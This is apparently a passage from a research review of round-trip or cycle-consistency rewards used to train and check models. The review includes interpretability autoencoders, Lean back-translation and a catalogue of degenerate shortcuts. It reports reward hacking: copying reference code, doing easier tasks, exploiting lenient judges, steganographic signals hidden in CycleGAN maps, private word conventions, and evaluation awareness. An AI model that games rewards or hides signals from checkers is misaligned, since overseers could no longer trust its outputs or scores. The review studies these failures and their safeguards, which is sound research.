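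GRPO may add to this effect because it reinforces everything the agent wrote in a high-scoring record, including the final answer. Final answers in high-scoring records are right more often than those in low-scoring records.

The instruction to write "N/A" means the backward model also judges whether the evidence is sufficient, so the reward tests more than reconstruction. For the question "Which pianist born in 1954 composed Wenji?", one search returned Liu Wenjin, a composer born in 1937. The result didn't identify the masked name, so the record got a low reward.

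This kind of training should help less as agents get better at searching, because their remaining mistakes will be in using the evidence. The results hint at this. Agents trained on correct answers did better with all three models on 2WikiMQA, which includes many comparisons like the one between Adomian and Keonjian. But An and colleagues don't sort the errors by cause, so there may be another explanation.

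### Rebuilding only part of the input

The answer to a mathematics problem rarely contains enough information to rebuild the whole problem. She, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *DuPO*, extend the round-trip reward to such tasks by dividing the input into a known part, $x_k$, and an unknown part, $x_u$. The backward step receives the output and the known part, and has to rebuild only the rest:

$$\hat{x}_u = M^{-1}(y, x_k), \qquad r = \text{sim}(x_u, \hat{x}_u)$$

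In mathematics, the unknown part can be a number in the problem, which the model works out from the answer in the backward step. Jiang and colleagues used the same method to choose between answers.

Unlike the search reward, this one depends on the answer. But it works only if the output and the known part together determine the hidden part. If the hidden part is the number of eggs in a box, and the question is only whether three boxes hold more than 40 eggs, "yes" fits any box size from 14 upwards.

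*DuPO* reports an average gain of 2.1 points in translation across 756 language directions, measured by COMET, a model that scores translations. Accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by an average of 6.4 points. Using the check only to choose among a model's answers raised performance by 9.3 points but required extra computation. Choosing answers this way doesn't change the model, so the model can't learn to produce wrong answers that pass the check, though any it does produce can still be selected.

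### Ranking captions before training

With pictures, a developer can run the round trips once and use the results many times. *Cycle Consistency as Reward* (Bahng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had several models write captions for the same picture. An image generator then drew a new picture from each caption, and the caption whose picture came closer to the original was ranked higher. The same process was applied to pictures generated from text. The paper collected 866,000 comparisons using 11 captioning models and four image generators.

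The researchers used these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts the winner and can score a new caption without generating a picture. On a benchmark of detailed captions, the reward model did better than the round-trip scores it had learned from. This may be partly because round-trip scores depend on chance, since the same caption can lead to a good or a bad picture. But averaging over several pictures didn't close the gap, and Bahng and colleagues found that extra pictures helped little beyond about five. An average for one caption still reflects anything the generator always draws badly, while a reward model trained on many pictures may be less affected by those errors.

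*CycleCap* (2026) runs the round trips during training instead of using stored comparisons. It uses the round-trip scores as the reward for GRPO, with a frozen image generator as the backward step. This saves the work of building a collection of comparisons, but it is riskier because a model that trains directly on the score can learn to exploit the generator's weaknesses. Few of the stored captions are likely to do so, because the models that wrote them hadn't trained on this score.

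### What has to stay fixed

The systems differ in what they leave unchanged while the model trains.

| System | Backward model | Similarity function | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Trains too | Probability of the original | Translators trained on human translations |
| Attia and Fikri | Trains too, as the same model | Character overlap | A translation model for 200 languages |
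| Kong and colleagues | Frozen copy of the model | Probability of the original | Models trained on chemistry tasks |
| An and colleagues | Frozen model from another company | Similarity in meaning | General assistants that can already search |
| Bahng and colleagues | Existing image generator | Similarity of pictures | Existing captioning models |

Freezing the backward model prevents the two steps from learning the same error. If the bookkeeper's model starts using a wrong exchange rate, the reward falls because the frozen model still uses the right one. If the backward model is also being trained, it can learn the same wrong rate, and the reward recovers.

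However, the frozen model's mistakes become the standard. If it has learned the wrong rate for a certain day, training rewards conversions at that rate and penalises correct ones, even if the forward model got most conversions right at first.

The similarity function can be a weak point even when it doesn't change. Attia and Fikri replaced chrF++ with BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings to score text. The translation model soon learned to produce English outputs that BLEURT scored highly, while its Central Aymara translations got much worse. An and colleagues also measured similarity with a trained model, and their agents still improved. One reason may be that a frozen model generates the reconstructed questions. In the BLEURT experiment, the model being trained produced the sentences that BLEURT scored, so it could adjust them directly.

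Some tasks also need a fixed rule for the intermediate output. In retrosynthesis, the input and output use the same notation, so a model can score well by echoing the input. Kong and colleagues guard against this with chemistry software that checks whether the output has the required form. ChemDFM's exact-match rate in retrosynthesis was 32.3% with this check and 15.7% without it. The check made almost no difference in two other tasks.

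None of these safeguards can replace a competent starting model. Kong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a general model that predicted 0.5% of reactions correctly before training on round trips and 0.3% afterward. If nearly all of a model's answers are wrong, GRPO mostly reinforces some wrong answers over others.

These rewards don't require reference answers, but the researchers needed such answers to find out whether the training had worked. In the BLEURT experiment, the reward kept rising while the translations got worse. Attia and Fikri discovered the problem because they were also comparing the translations with human ones.

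## Does a description that lets the original be rebuilt tell the truth about it?

A description can be full of false statements and still let a second model rebuild the original, because the model needs only enough clues to tell the original apart from the alternatives. In the best-studied case, which involves descriptions of a language model's internal state, training on reconstruction made the descriptions more informative but didn't make their individual claims more accurate.

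### How a false description can pass

Suppose a club buys bread, and its ledger entry reads "12 March, Rossi's Bakery, 90 dollars". One model describes the entry in a sentence, and a second model rebuilds the entry from that sentence.

| Description | What the second model does | Entry rebuilt? | Description true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The club paid Rossi's Bakery 90 dollars on 12 March | Copies the details | Yes | Yes |
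| The club paid Rossi's Bakery 90 dollars on 12 March for a birthday cake | Ignores the cake | Yes | No |
| The club paid Rossi's Bakery 900 dollars on 12 March | Divides the amount by ten | Yes | No |

The cake is padding that the entry has no place for, so the first model isn't penalized for inventing it unless a length limit forces it to be selective. The extra zero is a reversible error, like the wrong exchange rate, and the second model can learn to undo it if the two models train together. A length limit doesn't discourage this error, because the second model needs the false amount to rebuild the entry.

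### Turning a model's internal state into text

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*. These numbers carry what the model has computed so far, including what it will use to predict the next word. People can't read them directly and have no correct description to compare a new one with, so a round trip is an obvious thing to try.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one at Anthropic from three copies of the same model. The first copy stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the *verbalizer*, receives one activation and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens. The third, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and produces an activation. Both train to reduce the average squared distance between the original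 activation $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns from this error directly, while the verbalizer receives a higher reward the smaller the error is. The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

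A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and listed what a model would probably be using to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activations from the summaries. Supervised training brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs that skipped supervised training, the score rose while the descriptions became garbled.

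### Did the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew in advance what an activation should contain. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions rose from 83% to 86%.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions were connected to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. At the end of that line, before the model had written any more, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time this changed the rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house".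 This is better evidence than the reconstruction score because it doesn't depend only on the two trained models agreeing.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, give good evidence that the verbalizer does more than work out the nearby text and embellish it. They took copies of a model, each further trained to conceal a different secret word, and gave every copy the same prompt, which contained none of the words. Of the descriptions produced at positions in that prompt, 12% to 25% named the right copy's word, and at most 2.8% named another copy's. Because the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

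The descriptions can also help with auditing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an auditing agent had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. With the descriptions but not the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model.

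### How many of the statements are false?

A description that lets the original be rebuilt can still contain many false claims about it. In the couplet example, the description attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, which doesn't contain it. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of the claims about a passage's theme were true, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the passage. Given a text on Korean history, for example, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text didn't mention.

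A false claim can still help the reconstructor. If the activation mainly encodes that the text is about the Joseon dynasty, naming the wrong Joseon source conveys most of that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a single description were false. Repetition was a more useful sign, because claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

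The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstruction score rose, and the quality of the writing declined.

An independent experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave a worse result. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another from summaries they had told Claude to make false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in the descriptions and could give partial credit.

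| Summaries used at the start | FVE after the supervised start | FVE at the end | True claims after the supervised start | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made about eleven times as many true claims as the other. During the ordinary run, the score rose while the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds.

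Part of the explanation may be that the false summaries still tended to quote the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that last word, reached 0.67. Reconstruction seems to depend mostly on a few correct clues, so the rest of the description can be almost anything.

Training did remove padding. When the experimenters added a sentence to every summary calling for the destruction of Carthage, it disappeared within the first 100 training steps because it used up words without helping the reconstructor. That sentence was like the birthday cake in the ledger example, while the false claims that remained may be more like the extra zero.

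These figures come from one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's training recipe for it, so they probably overstate the problem for larger models. But they make it hard to treat a reconstruction score as a measure of truth.

### Is there a code in the wording?

Two models that train together could also develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader would miss. Networks that translate images have learned to hide signals in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code by altering the descriptions before the reconstructor received them. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but condensing also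 removes ordinary information.

This is good evidence against a code based on particular words or their order. It is weaker evidence against a code made of false claims, because a paraphrase preserves those. If the club paid the bakery 90 dollars, "The club paid the bakery 900 dollars" is still false when translated into French, and a reconstructor that has learned to divide by ten will still recover the entry.

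A verbalizer can also score well by copying the source text, which would be accurate but would tell an auditor nothing new. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave one version of the verbalizer the activations of 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system, so copying could earn a verbalizer much of its reward.

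### Can descriptions reveal what the model doesn't state?

Auditors are most interested in what a model infers but omits from its answers. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with Qwen3-8B, another small open model. They gave it blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked it to identify the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. They had removed any document that gave the answer away. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text.

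So the descriptions can reveal information that the model holds but doesn't use when asked. This test gives them less room to do so with a stronger model, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it might add its own inferences to what the activation contains.

In a second test, Qwen3-8B had to look up facts with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it made something up without admitting it. Some of the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". A third test checked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

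Better reconstruction didn't reliably improve these results. Every score that Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose during the first 100 training steps. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but only some of the scores kept rising. The hint test score stayed flat, and the scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell. The researchers suggest that useful details get left out of a short description when other details help reconstruction more.

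The researchers then rewarded truth separately. For the last 50 training steps, a judging model compared the claims with the source text and several possible continuations, and its verdict accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on the other tests except one that looked for concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they had tried a similar reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event, the ordinary version wrongly named particular universities, while the version trained with this reward throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement".

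That judge can check claims about the text but not claims about what the model was thinking. For example, Anthropic reports that descriptions showed signs of Claude recognising a test in 16% of runs of a coding safety evaluation, though Claude never mentioned it, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't confirm any single case, so they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The signs became rarer or stayed level in all eleven. That supports comparisons between evaluations, but the researchers warn against reading the percentages as the model's degree of belief.

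### Explaining a formal certificate

When the original is a formal object, software can compare the reconstruction with it fact by fact. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) did this at J.P. Morgan for compliance procedures. A *verification certificate* is a machine-checkable record of why a system obeys or breaks a rule. It might list the steps by which a payment could reach settlement without a sanctions check. One small network generates an English explanation of the certificate, copying step names directly from it. A second network rebuilds the certificate from the explanation, and a program checks the reconstruction for facts that weren't in the original.

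By this test, 90.0% of explanations for 420 certificates were sound, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general language models. However, the system that scored 90.0% could try up to 37 settings per certificate and, for many certificates, kept the explanation with the best reconstruction. Its best single setting scored 61.7%. Selecting explanations by their reconstructions raises the round-trip score whether or not it makes the explanations more accurate, and the language models' explanations were not selected this way.

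Rodriguez and colleagues call 90.0% a lower bound on the share of faithful explanations, because the second network failed on 3.6% of the reference explanations. This accounts for faithful explanations that fail the check, but not for unfaithful ones that pass it. If an explanation adds a false reason for a step and the second network ignores it, the rebuilt certificate will still be perfect.

The networks also needed examples to imitate, so the researchers trained them on 5,841 certificates paired with explanations built from 48 templates. Without this supervision, they write, the first network produces unintelligible text, the second learns nothing from it, and "the cycle collapses". In their conclusion, they say the round trip can be the only training signal, but they propose this for adapting the system to certificates from other software, when the first network would already be able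 to write English.

Their test for a private code is weaker than Anthropic's. They shuffled the words, swapped two step names or replaced the content with random tokens, which cut the score from 61.7% to 6.2%, 17.1% and 0% respectively. They take this as ruling out a private code, but all three changes also destroy the ordinary meaning, so the score would have collapsed whether it depended on a private code or on that meaning. A paraphrase would have distinguished the two.

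### Checking formalised mathematics

Mathematicians increasingly use models to translate theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Like the Dafny verifier, Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the share of one agent's translations that Lean accepted and the share that two judging models also accepted. The gap was 29.5 percentage points, and human reviewers confirmed translation errors in 23.8 of those points.

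A common check is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare it with the original. *FMC* (2025) used this check to filter competition problems, reasoning that models are better at translating out of Lean than into it. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, in which a judge must decide whether the back-translation implies the original and vice versa. A theorem that has lost part of its conclusion should fail the first test.

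Two papers show how often wrong statements pass. In *ASSESS*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,247 machine translations and tried back-translation as one of several automatic checks. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested back-translation with newer models on formulas from a standard mathematical handbook, using both planted and naturally occurring errors.

| Statements | Wrong ones that passed | Correct ones that failed |
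|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (Liu and colleagues) | 19 of 217 (9%) | 422 of 614 (69%) |
| Undergraduate problems (Liu and colleagues) | 55 of 172 (32%) | 134 of 244 (55%) |
| Handbook, planted errors (Mei and Douglas) | 8 of 160 (5%) | – |
| Handbook, past errors and misprints (Mei and Douglas) | 5 of 24 (21%) | – |

For the undergraduate problems, passing the check raised the chance that a statement was correct from 59% to only 67%. For the competition problems, passing raised that chance from 74% to 91%, but the check rejected more than two thirds of the correct statements. Some of these errors are mistakes in the labels, because the experts compared each translation with an existing Lean version that didn't always match the English.

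The newer models did better, but mostly on planted errors. The 24 errors from real work are a small sample, though they are closer to what a user would face. Among the planted errors, the check was worst at detecting missing content, passing five of the 12 statements that had lost part of the original. It also flagged 21 of 80 ordinary handbook statements, only four of which were wrong.

One of the real errors was in the ordering of a function's zeros. The handbook lists them by absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by real part. No such ordering of all the zeros exists, so the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Both the back-translation and the proof passed. Mei and Douglas found the error with a program that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and tests whether the proof still works.

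A translation can also be faithful to a false original. Another of their examples concerns functions that can be written as a series, $f(z) = a_0 + a_1 z + a_2 z^2 + \dots$, with $a_0$ not zero. The theorem claims that for each such function a single constant $C$ satisfies

$$\left|\,1 - \frac{a_0 + a_1 z + \dots + a_m z^m}{a_0}\,\right| \le C\,|z|^{m+1}$$

for every $m$ and every $z$ with $|z| \le 1$. The Lean version states exactly that, and the back-translation rightly matched. But if $f(z) = e^z$ and $m = 1$, the left side is $|z|$, so $C$ would have to be at least $1/|z|$, which grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. A program that put numbers into the formula found the counterexample, while every model that compared the two statements accepted the translation.

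## How can a model pass without doing what was asked?

A model can pass without doing the task if the backward step recovers the original some other way, or if the comparison misses what went wrong. Models not trained on round trips do this mostly by accident. Training on the round-trip score makes it more likely, and researchers have seen image networks and small translation models learn such shortcuts. They have observed this in large language models only a few times.

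### Seven shortcuts

A *degenerate solution* scores well on the round trip without doing the intended task. The table shows what seven would look like in the euro ledger.

| Shortcut | In the ledger | Evidence | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the input unchanged | Leave every amount in dollars | Rare in tested models, predicted for trained ones | Checking the output for the requested change |
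| Carry a copy of the original | Convert carelessly and attach the dollar ledger | Mostly predicted | Removing anything extra before the backward step |
| Do an easier version of the task | Convert the totals but not the payments | Seen in tested models | Grading a sample of outputs |
| Hide the original in the output | Encode the dollar amounts in spaces at the ends of lines | Seen in trained image networks | Noise, filtering or reformatting |
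| Drift into a private convention | Write "food" for "travel" and read it back as "travel" | Seen in trained translation networks | A backward model that didn't train with the forward model |
| Rely on context | Read the dollar amounts from a bank statement in the same folder | Seen in tested models | Removing the context |
| Exploit a lenient comparison | Garble the notes, which the program ignores | Seen in a trained translation model | A stricter comparison |

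Checking that the output differs from the input does little to catch copying, because a model could pass by changing only the currency signs. It is better to check that the new total is 0.9 times the old one, but a model could still pass by converting only the total.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper about training models to write fast code for graphics chips, reports both kinds of shortcut. The reward was based on the code's performance and didn't involve a round trip. Each task included a working but slower reference program written in PyTorch. In early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied or called the reference program instead of writing its own. It could rarely write a working program, so the copies were probably the only attempts that earned a reward, and training reinforced them heavily.

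The researchers switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which solved an easier version of some tasks. When asked to merge several operations into one efficient program, it merged the simple ones and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. Half-finished edits are a similar risk in round trips, and the audit by Laban and colleagues found partial attempts in about one in six steps.

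A model could also attach a copy of the original when the instruction doesn't ask for one. Search agents show a milder form of this problem, so An and colleagues masked the names in the agents' queries.

The backward step can also recover the original from information outside the intermediate output. For example, a function's name can reveal the code in its body, which is why Allamanis and colleagues measure forward lift.

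A lenient comparison can be hard to fix, because the model may learn to exploit another gap as training continues. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve round trips. The researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for similarity to human ones. At first they measured how many of the human points the model covered, and it learned to write far too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalises points the humans didn't make. Late in a longer training run, the model began repeating identical critiques, so they instructed the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

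The same could happen with a ledger. If a program checks only that every original payment appears in the reconstruction, a model can add any number of invented payments and still pass.

### Photographs hidden in maps

The clearest case of a hidden signal comes from CycleGAN, the system that turned pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned the maps back into photographs.

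The reconstructed photographs were suspiciously accurate. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction in exactly the right places. The researchers saw the same effect with nearly every photograph and with other image collections.

To look for the missing information, they increased the contrast within each small area of the generated map. This revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked empty. A real map processed the same way did not have this texture.

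They then added random noise to the map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert M^{-1}(y + z) - M^{-1}(y) \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the generated map, $z$ is the noise, and $M^{-1}$ is the backward network, which turns maps into photographs. $V$ was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, had much less effect. The backward network therefore got most of its information from a faint pixel-level pattern and little from the roads and buildings a person would see.

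In another experiment, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a field in the photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how the generated map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, the backward network drew both trees. The changes extended far beyond the trees, although the network could still draw a tree without the distant pixels. Adding one of the changes to the map of a different photograph didn't reliably produce a tree.

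The researchers could also make the backward network produce a particular photograph from almost any map by adjusting the map's pixels, and the altered map looked the same as before. The adjustment needed became smaller as CycleGAN's training went on, which suggests that the forward network was learning to encode fainter signals and the backward network was learning to respond to them.

The training rewards this behaviour. Many photographs fit the same map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. The model is penalised if the reconstructed photograph loses those details, and also if the discriminator can tell its map from an ordinary one. It can avoid both penalties by encoding the details in a faint texture on the map.

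The bookkeeper would create the same incentive by asking for whole euros and then requiring an exact match when the amounts are converted back to dollars. A model that followed the request would lose the cents and fail, but it could pass by encoding the cents in invisible spaces.

### Removing the hidden signal

In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem when they used CycleGAN to turn outline drawings of cell nuclei into realistic microscope images for training a program that finds nuclei. In one case, the generated image showed only one nucleus, but the backward network rebuilt the whole drawing almost perfectly. The discriminator didn't prevent this, because an image with missing nuclei still looks like a real microscope image.

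To fix this, the researchers filtered each image before the backward step. The filter uses a discrete cosine transform to separate the image into coarse and fine patterns, then deletes the finest half. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered image. The researchers compared this method with adding random noise and with a frozen network that removes noise. For each method, they trained a nucleus-finding program on the generated images and the rebuilt drawings, then tested it on real images.

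The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of reported nuclei that are real with the share of real nuclei found. The two columns differ in how much the reported outlines must overlap the true ones.

| Treatment before the backward step | F1 at 50% overlap | F1 at 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Filter | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Random noise | 50.3 | 44.5 |
| Frozen noise-removing network | 74.7 | 62.4 |

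Adding noise removed the hidden signal but made training unstable, and F1 scores varied widely over three runs. The noise-removing network left some of the signal in place, and its rebuilt drawings still contained nuclei that were missing from the images. A second, more uniform collection had less hidden information to remove, and the filter gained only 2 points at 50% overlap.

The filter made the check more reliable, but the forward step still left nuclei out of the generated images. The rebuilt drawings now left them out too, which suited Utz and colleagues because they could use each drawing as an accurate label for its image. A user who needed every nucleus to appear would only have learned that some were missing.

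Wu and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with StegoGAN, which passes the extra information along a separate path. When StegoGAN turns a map into a photograph, a small network separates the features that can appear in a photograph from those that can't, such as place names. Only the first group goes into the photograph. The rest goes directly to the backward step, and random noise destroys anything hidden in the photograph.

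StegoGAN is mainly meant to stop networks from adding things that aren't in the input. Real maps contain place names, so a CycleGAN that turns photographs into maps adds made-up ones to get its output past the discriminator. StegoGAN largely avoids this. On maps from the French national mapping agency, the share of pixels within five colour levels of the true map rose from 57.6% with CycleGAN to 74.8% with StegoGAN. In a test on brain scans of healthy people, the share of pixels that wrongly showed a tumour fell from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000.

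StegoGAN needs a penalty to limit how much the network sends through the separate route. Without one, the network can send everything through it, and when Wu and colleagues removed the penalty, the generated maps became far less realistic. How much to allow through is partly a matter of judgement, because almost any two collections of images differ in some details.

### English that stopped being English

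Two models that train together can also change what words mean. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained two small networks to translate French into German by way of English. The training scored only the final German sentence, so it could miss errors in the English, as a round trip can, even though the text never returned to French. The researchers kept correct English translations out of the training and used them to evaluate the intermediate English.

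Both networks first learned to translate using transcripts of talks. They then trained together on about 30,000 image captions. The French-to-English network received a higher reward when its partner assigned a higher probability to the correct German sentence. At the same time, the English-to-German network learned to produce that sentence from whatever English it received. The English could be no longer than the French, because otherwise the French-to-English network kept repeating words.

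The table shows BLEU scores for the English and the German.

| Training on captions | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the English-to-German network | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

When both networks trained without extra rewards, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by more than half. One English message read "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". The second network turned it into a perfect German sentence about a child sitting on a rock. The development set had 35 captions with the word "child" in the correct English, and the first network wrote "punk" for 15 of them. Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so "punk" must have acquired this meaning while the networks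 trained together.

The drift brought little benefit. Training only the second network produced about three quarters of the improvement in German and left the English unchanged. Adding rewards for readable English raised the German score further. Training therefore reached the private convention easily, even though the task had a better solution.

With both extra rewards, the first network's reward was roughly

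$$r = \log P(\text{German} \mid y) + \beta_1 \log P_{\text{English}}(y) + \beta_2 \log P(\text{picture} \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the English message and the two $\beta$s set the weight of each addition. The second term comes from a language model trained on English text. It rewards fluency but not accuracy. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a message that should mention two elephants and a lion. "Democracy is a political system" would be perfectly good English for it.

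The third term comes from a model that measures how well a sentence matches the photograph the caption describes, which ties the English to something outside the two networks. In one example, the network trained only for fluency wrote about an old man in a jacket, while the one that also had the picture reward kept the detail that the jacket was black. The researchers found no substitutions like "punk" when they used both rewards. Without the fluency reward, the picture reward did little for the English, which scored only 14.2.

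The best version used a language model trained on image captions. Its English scored 26.2, still slightly below the starting point. The remedy also needs a picture for every sentence. For a ledger, a euro bank statement could serve the same purpose as the picture if the forward and backward models didn't have access to it.

Larger language models can drift too when no part of the reward depends on readability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that mixed languages in its reasoning during reinforcement learning, which also included no round trip. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the mixing steadily increased unless the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language. That reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly.

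### Tested models and trained models

A model that is only tested on round-trip consistency has never been rewarded for its score. It passes without doing what was asked when its usual behavior happens to suit the check, for example when it translates an idiom word for word or leaves an edit half finished. Training a model on the score changes that behavior.

Allamanis and colleagues limit their claims to the first situation. They note that a forward model could ignore its instruction and recite the code, which the backward model could then copy for a perfect score. They consider this unlikely after ordinary training but write that it "can arise naturally" if developers train a model on the round-trip score. Laban and colleagues give much the same warning about document editing. Neither team trained a model to test this.

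A shortcut can be too rare to notice in a test but common enough to appear in training. Suppose a model copies one ledger in 1,000. A tester who reads 100 outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing a copy. A training run with 2,000 ledgers and eight attempts at each will contain about 16 copies.

Now suppose one of those copies scores 1.0, while the seven honest conversions in its group score 0.9. The mean is 0.9125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, so under GRPO the advantages are

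$$A_{\text{copy}} = \frac{1.0 - 0.9125}{0.033} \approx 2.65, \qquad A_{\text{honest}} = \frac{0.9 - 0.9125}{0.033} \approx -0.38$$

A model that never copies gives training nothing to reinforce, which is one reason a competent starting model helps.

Few published experiments have shown a language model gaming a round-trip reward. The clearest example is Attia and Fikri's BLEURT experiment. The garbled descriptions in some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs may be another. Allamanis, Laban and their colleagues predict copying for code and documents, but it has not been demonstrated.

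This is weak evidence that the risk is small. Most of the researchers who trained on round trips expected trouble and built in protections, such as frozen backward models and masked names. Short training runs could also end before the problem appears. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which doesn't use round trips, a model received reward for answers that an evaluator approved. Accuracy rose, then levelled off. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising.

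### What do the safeguards catch?

The table compares four safeguards. It assumes that whoever judges the output is competent and sees all of it.

| Shortcut | Judging the output directly | Different or frozen backward model | Information bottleneck | Uninformative baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input unchanged | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Attached copy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Easier version | Yes | No | No | No |
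| Hidden signal | Rarely | Partly | Yes | No |
| Private convention | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Context | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lenient comparison | Yes | No | No | Partly |

**Judging the output directly** catches the most, but it gives up much of the convenience of a round trip. Someone has to specify what a good output looks like or trust a model to recognise one. If a model judge's verdict is part of the reward, the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge. In the meta-evaluation experiment, the model learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and its reasoning became formulaic and detached from the problem. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this collapse. For the bookkeeper, this would mean preparing a correct euro ledger for one in every hundred prompts.

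Narrow checks can support a general judge. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trains translation models on untranslated text by scoring the translations directly. A model can game a quality score used alone, so the method also checks the language of the output and whether its words correspond to those in the source. A developer can also keep a judge out of the reward and use it only to inspect samples, so that the model isn't trained against it.

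**A different or frozen backward model** is the best defence against private conventions. An ordinary English-to-German translator would not turn "punk" into the German for "child", so a much lower score with a new backward model than with the usual one is a warning sign. This check requires a second model and raises some false alarms, because the new model may misinterpret a good output. It also doesn't catch outputs that copy the input, since any model can recover the input from a copy.

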